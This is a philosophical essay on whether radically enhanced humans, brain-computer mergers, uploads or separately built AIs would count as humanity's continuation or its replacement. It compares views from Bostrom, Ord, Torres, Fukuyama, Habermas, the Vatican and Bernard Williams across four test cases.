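# Transformation or replacement: when a radically changed humanity is still humanity

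## The routes of change and four test cases

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, so that they can live far longer, think better and perhaps one day do without a body. Its supporters expect this to lead to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. Philosophers disagree about whether posthumans would still count as humanity. The change would be a transformation if they did, since humanity would have survived it, and a replacement if they were something else existing in humanity's place. "Succession" is a neutral term for either case and means only that later beings take over the place humans now hold.

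In 2026 the argument is mostly about AI. Journalists have begun to write about "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans then died out. The idea is decades old. The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits earlier versions to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke in favor of AI that remains a tool.

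Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who works on the ethics of human extinction, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the new label is misleading because many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from *Homo sapiens*. These people want the posthumans to be "extensions of us", meaning people who have enhanced themselves, merged with machines or moved into computers. AI successionists would instead build new minds from scratch, with no human ancestry. Torres calls both aims pro-extinctionist.

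That word is Torres's, and most of the people Torres applies it to would reject it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants "to augment and elevate people" and does not want to build "entities to replace them". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres 2026) contrasts this with Altman's 2017 proposal that humans merge with machines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of radically modifying human biology, but Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. The label fits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares least well, because they campaign against building superintelligent AI on the ground that it would cause human extinction. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres replies that the two do not actually care whether the species survives. Torres accepts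 that a person can want posthumans and also want *Homo sapiens* to live on beside them, but thinks that unenhanced humans would not last. Someone who doubts that forecast has no reason to accept the label. Torres's wider term for the outlook is "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements from transhumanism to longtermism. That term is also contested, and Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether it is informative.

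The label covers both humans who have been through a change and successors whom humans build separately, and the two are worth distinguishing. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, clearly has separate successors in mind. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as holding that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, though the machines may displace them from existence. Other statements are harder to place. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as support for replacing humans with machines. Musk did not say whether any humans would go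 too.

Torres has also drawn the line in more than one place. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) grouped people who want to turn their own minds into software with people who want to build autonomous AIs, since both would do away with biology, and separated them from people who want to keep a living body and improve it. A year later, Torres counted would-be uploads among the "extensions of us" instead. The 2025 line depends on what the successors are made of, and the 2026 line depends on where they come from. Uploaded minds fall on different sides of these two lines, which is a good part of why they are so hard to classify.

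### What the changes would do to a person

Radical enhancement would use genetic, medical or electronic means to raise a person's capacities far beyond the present human range. The hopes of enthusiasts listed in Asterisk include indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. The enhanced person would still be a living organism. Torres (2023) points out in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* that people who had stopped aging could still die in an accident or an attack. An adult who took up such enhancements would remember what life was like before. A child whose parents had chosen genetic changes would have no earlier state to remember. In that case no single person goes through the change, which shows only when one compares generations. The investor Peter Thiel wants this route and no other. He told an interviewer that people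 should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but said of becoming a computer program, "I'd rather have my body."

In a merger, a person keeps the brain they were born with, but part of their thinking happens outside it. The link would be a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, like the ones Musk's company Neuralink is trying to develop. At first the person might use the AI much as people now use a search engine, only faster. With a close enough connection, memories, calculations and eventually decisions could come from either the brain or the AI, and the person might be unable to tell which. The two would then be working as one mind, or at least as one unit. People sometimes use "merging" more loosely, for anything from friendship with a chatbot to leaving the brain behind.

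Uploading would leave the brain behind by recreating a particular person's mind as software that copies the brain's workings. Some proposals involve gradual replacement, which would swap brain cells for artificial parts one by one. Others involve scan-and-copy, which would scan the whole brain and run the copy elsewhere. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns quotes Nick Bostrom, a well-known writer on transhumanism, who describes a successful upload as keeping the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It would lose the body, and with it disease and physical pain. Finneron-Burns expects emotional pain to remain and leisure to grow, since staying alive would take much less work.

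Torres predicts that uploads would end up in one digital hive mind, because they could share memories and personality traits at the click of a button and the boundaries between individuals would grow porous. This is a forecast about how uploads would use their new abilities. Copying a brain doesn't join it to any other, and a society of uploads could decide to keep its members apart. But because an upload is software, anyone with access to the file could run a second copy, and Torres takes this as a reason to doubt that an upload would be the same person at all.

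### Terminal, final and phyletic extinction

Most people take "human extinction" to mean *Homo sapiens* disappearing as the dodo did. Torres has distinguished several meanings of the phrase, but has not used the same terms throughout. In the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres used "terminal extinction" for a case in which the population falls permanently to zero and leaves no successors. In the articles of 2023 and 2025, terminal extinction no longer requires a lack of successors, and a separate term, "final extinction", covers that condition. The later usage is more helpful because it allows for a species that dies out but leaves successors.

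Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction means that it dies out for good and leaves none. Phyletic extinction means that a species ends by changing into another species, without its line of descent dying out. A species that ends this way has no living members left, so phyletic extinction of *Homo sapiens* is one form of terminal extinction. It cannot be final extinction, because the changed descendants are successors.

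One event can therefore be extinction in one sense and not in another. Torres imagines genetic engineers producing a new posthuman species within a generation or two, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. That is terminal extinction but not final extinction. More surprisingly, the same is true of the standard scenario in which an AI kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including the AI. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen and still have quite different futures in mind.

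### Four test cases

Arguments about succession tend to shift from one route of change to another, so it helps to compare what each view of humanity implies about the same few cases.

1. *Slow enhancement.* Over many generations parents choose genetic changes for their children, and adults add medical and electronic ones. No generation differs much from the one before. After some thousands of years nobody alive could have children with a person of 2026, and no unenhanced people remain.
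2. *Merger within a lifetime.* Everyone alive joins their brain to an AI system, so closely that by old age none of them thinks alone. They keep their living bodies and go on having children, who join in their turn.
3. *Uploading within a year.* Everyone becomes software, and twelve months after the first upload no biological human is left. The uploads seem to remember their earlier lives. Nobody grows new human bodies later on.
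4. *Separate AIs.* Engineers build a population of AIs without copying anyone's brain. People then stop having children, under no pressure from anyone, and die of old age. The AIs carry on.

Nobody kills anyone or forces anyone to take part in these cases. A massacre would be terrible on almost any view, which would settle the verdict before the question of continuity came up. Uploading may be an exception, since some philosophers think that a person who uploads dies. The cases leave open whether that is true, and whether the separate AIs are conscious, which on some views decides the verdict.

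| Case | Terminal extinction? | Phyletic extinction? | Final extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow enhancement | Yes, once the descendants are another species | Yes | No |
| Merger within a lifetime | No | No | No |
| Uploading within a year | Yes | Doubtful: uploads are copies, not offspring | No, if uploads are successors |
| Separate AIs | Yes | No | No, if any later intelligence is a successor |

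The merger case is not extinction in any of the three senses, because a person with a device in their head is still a member of *Homo sapiens*. Yet it might change what goes on in people's minds more than the first few centuries of slow enhancement would. Uploading and separate AIs get nearly the same entries, although everyone's memories and character carry on in some form with uploading and nobody's do with separate AIs. Counting species therefore does not distinguish transformation from replacement. The cases also differ in speed, so a reader who feels easier about slow enhancement than about uploading could imagine uploading spread over ten generations to find out whether the speed or the route caused the feeling.

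### Persistence, survival and value

People who argue about such cases often fail to separate the questions of whether humanity persists, whether each person survives, and whether the outcome is good. Torres moves directly from the end of *Homo sapiens* to a charge of favoring extinction. Some of the writers Torres criticizes define humanity so broadly that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not count as human extinction. Torres calls this a linguistic trick, which is harsh because these writers state their definitions openly. But Finneron-Burns, writing less polemically, also finds that many philosophers build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definitions of it.

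Whether humanity persists depends on how it is defined, and the definitions conflict. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes uploads and, read literally, intelligent AIs of any kind. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, would extend the word to any new moral agents that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that humanity would end in the uploading case even if the uploads could do everything people can.

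Whether each person survives is a separate question from whether humanity does. Everyone alive in 1850 is dead, but hardly anyone thinks humanity has ended since. Slow enhancement raises no new worry about personal survival, because each generation lives and dies much as people always have, though perhaps later. In the separate-AI case, people die of old age, as they would have if nobody had built the AIs. In the uploading case, if the uploads are not the people whose brains they copy, everyone on Earth has died within the year, even if humanity survives under a broad definition. Merger raises a milder form of the same worry, about how much of the person remains at the end.

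Whether humanity persists also doesn't settle whether the outcome is good. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people should "engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller accepts that this would replace the human species and recommends it anyway. Finneron-Burns, by contrast, describes a world in which the species survives but every human leads a wretched life, and there seems little to celebrate. Torres uses the term "normative extinction" for a future in which humans leave successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The term labels a value judgment as extinction, and it is clearer to make the judgment directly. Someone could consistently hold that humanity would persist through the uploading case, that every individual would die in it, and that the result would still be better than the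 world it replaced.

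## The view that humanity is its capacities and values

The broadest definitions of humanity come from philosophers who study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. They had to decide whether a world of posthumans would count as such a disaster, and Bostrom thought it need not. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as a Global Priority*, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Finneron-Burns quotes his reason, which is that he doubts membership of a biological species "tracks what we have reason to value". People might evolve, or modify themselves, until they could no longer have children with anyone alive today. Whether that was bad would depend on what they had become, and Bostrom thinks it might be very desirable.

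Ord bases his broad use of the word "humanity" on morality. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he explains that he writes about humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. He would therefore include any other such beings that humans "somehow give rise to", according to a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, he said that a broader definition of humanity could also reach back further than the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*.

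The two definitions differ on the AI that kills everyone to make paperclips. It is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a literal reading of Bostrom's definition humanity has survived. Bostrom would still call this an existential catastrophe, because he also counts the permanent and drastic loss of "potential for desirable future development" as one. On Ord's definition humanity is gone, since the AI doesn't respond to moral reasons, and this is the more natural conclusion. Intelligence alone is therefore too weak a requirement, and most people drawn to this view also want the successors to share some human values.

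### The argument in steps

Bostrom and Ord each stipulated a meaning for a word to use in writing about risk. A stipulation can't be false, but it doesn't show that posthumans would be humanity in the sense most people care about. Showing that takes an argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. What people prize in humanity is reason, response to moral reasons, art, knowledge and flourishing.
2. Beings with quite different bodies could have all of these.
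3. So the species could disappear without the loss of anything people prize in humanity.
4. Humanity lasts for as long as the things people prize in it last.
5. So losing the species need not be losing humanity.

The first step has good support. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Johann Frick, who finds humanity special for its complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history. Another philosopher, Derek Parfit, described people who think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would cut off the sciences, the arts and progress toward a just world. Ord writes that he loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish" and not because its members are *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns also offers a thought experiment, the Stupid Virus, in which an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. The victims have no complex language, art or science,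 and many people would say that humanity had ended even though the victims are still *Homo sapiens*.

Some transhumanists would add the ability to remake oneself to the list. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* traces this idea to Pico della Mirandola, whose *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1496) has God tell mankind to fashion itself in whatever form it prefers. If self-transformation is the most human trait, then leaving *Homo sapiens* behind would be characteristically human. Bostrom does not rely on this argument. He points out that people have resisted many great inventions and persecuted the inventors, and that being part of human nature is no reason to think a trait good. His caution also bears on the list, which describes humanity at its best and leaves out cruelty and callousness, though these are as typical of humans as music is.

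The second step is easy to accept for people with altered genes, who would still think with living brains, but harder for software. Nobody has shown that a program that reasons and composes music also has experiences, which flourishing presumably requires.

The fourth step is the weakest. A blind man may prize his guide dog entirely for its skill and good temper. If it dies and a charity sends another just as skilled and good-tempered, the new dog has everything he prized in the old one, but it is a different dog. The Stupid Virus case does not answer this objection. It suggests that the survival of the species is not enough for humanity to survive, but leaves open whether the species is needed as well, which is what Finneron-Burns concludes.

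Torres, writing in Salon (2023), complains that transhumanists and their allies care about final extinction, and about successors who lack something important, but not about terminal extinction. This is a fair account of where the argument leads, but someone who accepts the argument can still care about the end of the species, just as people can mourn a dead language while knowing that the grandchildren of its last speakers are doing well in another one.

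### What a person might gain

The argument so far shows at most that little need be lost, but Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that a great deal could be gained. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, which is a "general central capacity" far above the maximum that any current human can reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: healthspan (the ability to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition (memory and reasoning, as well as the appreciation of such things as music and humor), and emotion (the ability to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people). Somebody who was still vigorous at 170 but otherwise ordinary would therefore be posthuman.

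Bostrom's claims are modest in form. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people alive now there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He sets aside whether becoming posthuman is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

Bostrom thinks most people already want more healthy years than they admit. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people answered the first question in a way that made them sound at peace with death. He gives more weight to the views of people who are already old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health. These patients are in the best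 position to judge, and they mostly want to go on living. This is decent evidence that more healthy years would be good for people, but because the patients have lived lives of ordinary length, we can't learn much from them about life after 400.

On cognition, Bostrom observes that musically gifted people seem at least as keen to become more musical as people with no ear for music, though he admits that this is anecdotal. If extra ability stays rewarding all the way up the human range, it would be a strange coincidence for the rewards to stop where that range ends. Emotion is the hardest of the three capacities to define, since people disagree about which emotional make-up is best. He suggests that adults may not understand the appeal of posthuman feelings, just as children don't understand the appeal of romantic love.

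An argument from ignorance underlies this view. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees land stretching to the horizon, and reasons that so much land must contain something of great value. Likewise, the range of possible posthuman lives is far larger than the range of human ones. His essay *Transhumanist Values* compares people today to chimpanzees, who cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy. Both comparisons support the claim that very good posthuman lives are possible, but neither shows how to find them, and the unexplored possibilities may also include terrible lives.

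A good posthuman life is also not much use to a person who has to stop existing to get it. The American Scholar objects that Ord promises future flourishing to "us", but human minds and bodies can improve only so far, and whoever flourishes beyond that limit may be somebody else. Bostrom illustrates the worry with an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs and the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, even by Bloggs's own standards. But Bloggs could become Haydn only by losing all his memories, goals and skills and his whole personality, and then it is not clear that Bloggs would still exist to benefit.

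Bostrom thinks someone could become posthuman and still be the same person. The case for this is strongest when the change is gradual, adds to old abilities without sacrificing any, and happens in steps that the person freely and competently chooses. It also helps if the person can still use the old abilities sometimes, keeps their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships, and can fit the change into the story of their life. Not every condition has to hold. People remain the same people through migration and religious conversion, and Bostrom sees no reason to apply a stricter test to technological change.

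Bostrom's favorite comparison is with growing up. An adult has vastly greater powers than an infant and remembers nothing of infancy. If a generous standard of identity counts the infant and the adult as the same person, it also counts a human and the posthuman they become as the same person. A strict standard would count them as different people in both cases, yet nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to grow up. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to large changes as such. It works less well for an adult, who has settled commitments that an infant lacks. Bostrom allows for this with the example of Mr. Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife. She wants above all for him to stay human, so becoming posthuman might be bad for him on the whole.

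Bostrom writes about individuals in that essay, but his answer matters for humanity too. If everyone alive became posthuman on these terms, every member of humanity would still exist afterward, and it would be odd to say that something else had replaced humanity. This is probably the best reason for counting posthumans as humanity, and it does not depend on the doubtful fourth step. But it covers only people who go through the change themselves, so it does not apply to distant descendants produced by thousands of years of slow enhancement, or to AIs built separately.

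### Which traits should carry on

For successors of those kinds, much depends on which traits they would have. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to list the traits he would want. He begins by imagining AIs and cyborgs that settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly. They argue about politics, put up monuments and make art that present-day humans could not understand. Alexander would call this future "basically fine", even if humans eventually died out. He contrasts it with one in which a mindless paperclip-maker erases every record of human history because the records contain useful atoms.

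Alexander puts consciousness first on his list, since a universe without it might have lost everything. He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete humans would be conscious, but he fears that only a few kinds of information processing may produce consciousness. He also wants the successors to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, a condition missing from Frick's list and Ord's definition. Next he lists art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of this would arise in almost any capable system, because even an AI built only to make paperclips would need physics. But he thinks music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, in which case ruthless optimization for some other goal could remove it.

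The list does not settle the matter for Alexander, however. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the planet. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than humans. He is still confident that people should fight them off if they can, citing the basic rights to life, liberty and property. Likewise, he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not use force.

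The rights explain why people may resist an invasion, but the aliens violate no one's rights if humans die out from natural causes and the aliens settle the empty planet a thousand years later. Even if those aliens had every trait on Alexander's list, hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived.

### Continued or merely matched

The hardest problem for the capacities view is that civilizations unconnected to ours could also have reason, art and moral response. If having these capacities were enough to be humanity, an alien civilization that has them now would already be part of humanity, and it would keep humanity going if everyone on Earth died tomorrow. But the aliens would only resemble humanity, not continue it, and a definition based on capacities alone cannot distinguish the two.

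The phrase "Earth-originating" in Bostrom's 2013 definition excludes aliens, but it includes any intelligent species that might evolve on Earth from a surviving animal after human extinction. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, considered such a "substitute species" and concluded that its fate would not strictly belong to humanity's future. That conclusion is surely right, but it doesn't fit the 2013 definition. Convergence Analysis notices this problem and prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants".

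A defender of this view can reply that the capacities must also be inherited from humans. Ord's wording already contains this requirement, because his new moral agents are ones that humans "give rise to". The requirement excludes the aliens and the substitute species but includes uploads and genetically altered grandchildren. It also raises the question of what counts as inheritance, since Ord's "somehow" allows for having children, copying a brain, or training a machine on human writing.

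The reply weakens the case for valuing humanity's survival in particular. Bostrom dropped the species because it doesn't track what people have reason to value. But if capacities are what matter, ancestry doesn't track value either, since a civilization descended from humans and an equally good one that is not should matter equally. Convergence Analysis accepts this. On its preferred definition, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad, because unrelated moral agents might do just as well with the part of the universe that humans would have used. It considered and rejected defining the catastrophe as a loss of potential for value anywhere in the universe. Someone who accepts this position can still hold that humanity consists of inherited capacities, but has to give up the idea that its survival is always what counts.

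### The four test cases

On this view, slow enhancement is clearly a transformation. The descendants inherit reason, art and moral response from their parents in the ordinary way, and it doesn't matter that they belong to another species. It would be a replacement only if parents chose to remove these capacities, for instance by making each generation more docile and less curious.

Merger also counts as transformation, as long as the joined minds can still do what people value. Alexander's list adds the condition that they remain many minds. He doubts that merger will happen by default, and suspects that the rewiring it requires would leave it unclear in what sense the brain was still one's own. That uncertainty may not matter to humanity's survival on the capacities view.

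On this view, humanity would also survive uploading if the uploads were conscious, even if scanning killed every person who went through it. But if scanning did kill them, Bostrom's argument from growing up would no longer apply, because none of them would have lived to enjoy the new capacities.

People who hold this view disagree about the separate AIs. If only capacities matter, the AIs are humanity as long as they have the right traits, just as the uploads are. If the capacities must also be inherited, the answer depends on whether building something counts as passing capacities on to it. Ord's wording suggests that it does. He would then have to count this case as a transformation, provided the AIs respond to moral reasons, even though no person's memories, character or family line would carry on in them.

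## The view that human nature or the human kind must be kept

Many people cannot accept that humanity would live on as a population of programs, however well the programs reasoned or composed. Some of them believe that human nature is the source of human dignity, so altering it puts that dignity at risk. Others make no such claim, but think people may care about their own kind simply because it is theirs, as parents love their children without thinking them better than other children. An objection to one of these positions often doesn't apply to the other.

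### Factor X and equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the argument from dignity its best-known secular form in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He welcomes technology with clearly therapeutic aims but opposes attempts to redesign the species. His main fear is that biotechnology will "alter human nature and thereby move us into a 'posthuman' stage of history" (quoted in First Things' review of the book).

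Fukuyama's reason is political. Liberal democracies give everyone the same basic rights, although people differ in strength, talent and wealth. He thinks this makes sense only if all humans share something beneath their differences, which he calls Factor X. The Christian Century lists its ingredients as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. No single ingredient is enough, since a chimpanzee has emotions and a computer can process language. Factor X is the whole that these ingredients form together in a human being, which Fukuyama traces to human genes. An interview, Christianity Today's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), connects the argument with American history. Black people, women and others fought for generations for full political rights, and genetic engineering could undo their success by creating classes of people who are unequal by nature.

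In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom replies that Fukuyama's argument rests on three assumptions: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. The second is especially doubtful, because few people would deny rights to a visitor from another planet who could reason, suffer and keep promises.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) also distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have to very different degrees. Bostrom argues that posthumans could have both kinds without anyone else losing dignity. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else, whereas Fukuyama seems to assume that the total amount of moral recognition is fixed.

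That history supports Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. Reformers could point out that the excluded groups had the same capacities as the people who excluded them, whereas enhanced people would have greater capacities than everyone else. His better reply is that modern societies already function even though their members have very unequal abilities. If equal rights can survive the present range of abilities, they may survive a wider one, though no society has yet had citizens who live for centuries and outthink everyone else. Whether such citizens would have a higher moral status matters most to the people who decline enhancement.

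Fukuyama's argument therefore still works as a warning about politics, but it doesn't show that posthumans would not be humanity. A posthuman with more reason, more language and a wider range of emotions would seem to have Factor X too. To deny this, Fukuyama has to hold that the balance among the traits matters as much as the traits themselves. He has argued that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. He may be right about some of these pairs, but that is a reason not to remove particular emotions, and it has little bearing on living to 170.

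### Designed children

Jürgen Habermas, the German social philosopher, objects to parents choosing their children's genes. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) he argues that people can see themselves as the sole authors of their lives partly because nobody decided what they would be like at the start. A daughter whose parents pushed her toward music can rebel, and as an adult she can argue with them about her upbringing. If they selected her genes for musical talent, she can't undo their choice by arguing, and she can never shape them in the same way. In a sentence that Bostrom quotes, Habermas fears that her knowledge of this might "undermine the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings".

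Bostrom replies that a person whose genes others had selected would have as much choice over her life as if chance had selected them, and more if the changes made her healthier, more talented or better at controlling herself. He recalls that critics in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilization, and that they were entirely wrong. He adds that nobody would propose a ban on playing Mozart to pregnant women if it turned out to make their children musical. The German philosopher Hans Jonas had warned that genetic planning would put the living in bondage to the dead. Bostrom answers that later generations, with better technology, could reverse any changes they disliked.

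These replies deal well with the claim that a designed child would have fewer options, but they don't quite meet Habermas's complaint, which is about the child's relation to the particular people who made the decision. Nor is in vitro fertilization a close parallel, since couples who use it to conceive are not usually choosing a child's talents. So Habermas has a fair objection to parents who select traits to suit their own plans. The objection is much weaker against resistance to disease or a better memory, which would help with almost any life the child might choose. Habermas also accepts genetic treatment for serious illness if the future person can be presumed to agree to it. His objection doesn't apply to adults who change themselves. And even if he is right that such parents wrong their child, the child may still belong to humanity.

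Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, thinks people should respect their own nature as a gift. He writes that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might dehumanize him too. He predicts that complete technical control over human nature would inevitably end in mediocrity and drug-induced contentment, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that most of Huxley's characters are less capable than present-day people because their rulers deliberately stunted them. This is a good answer to Kass's prediction, though Bostrom agrees with him that some changes to human nature would be debasing.

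The political philosopher Michael Sandel also appeals to the idea of a gift. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he worries that parents who design their children will lose their openness to what they did not choose, and that successful people who owe less to luck will feel less solidarity with the unsuccessful. These worries give parents reason to examine their motives and governments reason to watch the social effects. But they concern the character of people who choose enhancement, and do not settle whether the enhanced would still be human.

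### Is there a nature to keep?

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan agrees with Bostrom that a trait is not good just because it belongs to human nature, which includes both good and bad traits. Someone who wants to preserve compassion should therefore defend compassion directly. Buchanan also doubts that human traits are so tightly connected that changing one must damage the rest. This is partly a question for biologists, and there is a good case for caution about changing any given trait until they can answer it for that trait.

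In his 1986 paper "On Human Nature", the philosopher of biology David Hull denied that there is any fixed human nature. He argued that species vary at any given time and change over time. A trait that every human has today may be rare later, and other animals may have it too. Someone who never learns a language is no less human for that. Hull took species to be historical individuals, held together by descent. He saw no reason why people must be essentially alike to have rights.

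In Macmillan's extract from his book *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama presents the opposing view that humans have no fixed characteristics except a general ability to choose what to be. He answers by defining human nature statistically, as whatever is typical of the species for genetic reasons. Human height, for example, varies but still has a normal range.

This definition avoids Hull's objection, but it makes human nature a poor basis for dignity, because people far from the average have as much dignity as anyone. Averages can also change. If genetic changes raised lifespans to 200 over ten generations, living to 200 would be typical, and so part of human nature by Fukuyama's definition. He would need another reason to prefer the old average.

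### Two Vatican documents of 2026

Catholic writers have a further reason to keep human nature, since they believe that God gave it to humans. In March 2026 the Vatican published the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a long study of transhumanism and posthumanism by a panel of Catholic theologians. They understand posthumanism as the more radical doctrine, which questions whether any human form is worth keeping. They hold that dignity is a gift that no one constructs or acquires, and that the body is part of this gift. They give particular attention to disability, writing that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life and that a disability can be an inescapable part of who a person is. In their view, humanity needs salvation, in which God respects human beings and does not replace them, rather than "an evolutionary leap beyond the present condition".

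If dignity is a gift from God, it doesn't depend on the ability to reason or make moral choices. This account therefore covers people whom Factor X seems to leave out, such as newborn babies, who lack these abilities, and people with severe dementia, who may have lost them. But the argument can persuade only people who believe in God, and even for them, it is not obvious that God would withhold the same gift from enhanced descendants.

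Two months later, Pope Leo XIV wrote more bluntly in his encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He accepts technology that relieves suffering and opens up new possibilities, but he rejects an outlook that treats human beings as something to perfect, because people who adopt it may find it easier to regard some lives as less worthy and to demand sacrifices from the most vulnerable. He also argues that people often flourish through their limitations, since illness, loss and failure are occasions for compassion and generosity. He thinks eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire too.

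The worry about the vulnerable resembles Fukuyama's, and people who are not religious can share it. The argument from limitations is weaker. Leo describes the essence of humanity as "the capacity for relationship and love", and a 300-year-old could presumably have that capacity. The argument therefore depends on whether enhancement would remove the vulnerability that love requires. People who live for centuries could still quarrel, grieve and die in accidents. Leo's argument is strongest against the hope, held by only some transhumanists, of a life with no suffering at all.

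Delio (2026), a Catholic critic of the encyclical, objects in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* that its answer to the question of what it means to be human amounts to "remain", which she finds too small for the Christian tradition. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit paleontologist in her title, believed humanity was still evolving toward God. Leo allows for an authentic "more than human", but holds that people reach it through God's grace, not technology.

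### Loyalty to one's own kind

Someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that human nature is sacred, or even especially good. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that there is reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even when something better could replace it, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, explain how this view applies to the human species. For example, the value of the Great Pyramid might be reason enough not to demolish it, even if builders could then put up a finer one in its place. People also value things for their personal connection with them, as a family may keep a shaky dining table because of the conversations they have had around it.

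Cohen thought both attitudes were appropriate toward humanity, because human beings are valuable creatures and "they are us". He would not want to remove all their bad traits, even envy, because these are part of the package that people cherish. This answers Buchanan's point directly, since someone who cherishes the whole package need not show that every part of it is good.

Cohen admitted that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep what exists. Pugh and colleagues add that many enhancements, such as longer life, would preserve what people value, and that improving human nature is not the same as replacing it wholesale. They are right that Cohen's attitude gives no general objection to enhancement. It gives an objection to replacement, which can be applied only if one already knows which changes are replacements. Cohen's argument does not show whether a posthuman population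 would be like a restored pyramid, which is still the old pyramid, or like a new one built on the same site.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the species in his posthumous essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams starts by denying that there is a cosmic point of view from which anything matters. Humans are important to humans, however, and the people who discuss ethics are all human. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking anything else about those inside.

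Williams's opponents think moral importance depends on features such as rationality or the ability to feel, whatever the species. He asks why those features count. If they count because they matter to us, being human matters to us too. If they are supposed to be better absolutely, his opponents are relying on the cosmic point of view again. Some philosophers try to avoid this by asking what an ideal observer who felt all the world's suffering impartially would want. Williams replies that such an observer would find the experience unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Human ethics needs no such authority, because people already have sympathies and can extend them to others, including animals.

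Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than humans, and who conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the universe. He asks anyone tempted to agree, "Which side are you on?", a question quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). People who believe only in rationality and similar values would find it hard to justify resisting the aliens. Others could appeal to loyalty to the species, much as a people might defend its culture against a group that wanted to absorb it. Williams recognizes that such loyalties have encouraged much lying and violence, and he claims only that loyalty to the species is a coherent ethical idea that people already have.

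Scott Alexander would fight the alien fleet he imagines because it violates people's rights. Williams's reason, loyalty to humanity, is broader because it also applies when nobody's rights are at stake. In the case of separate AIs, for instance, it would give people a reason to object, or at least to start families.

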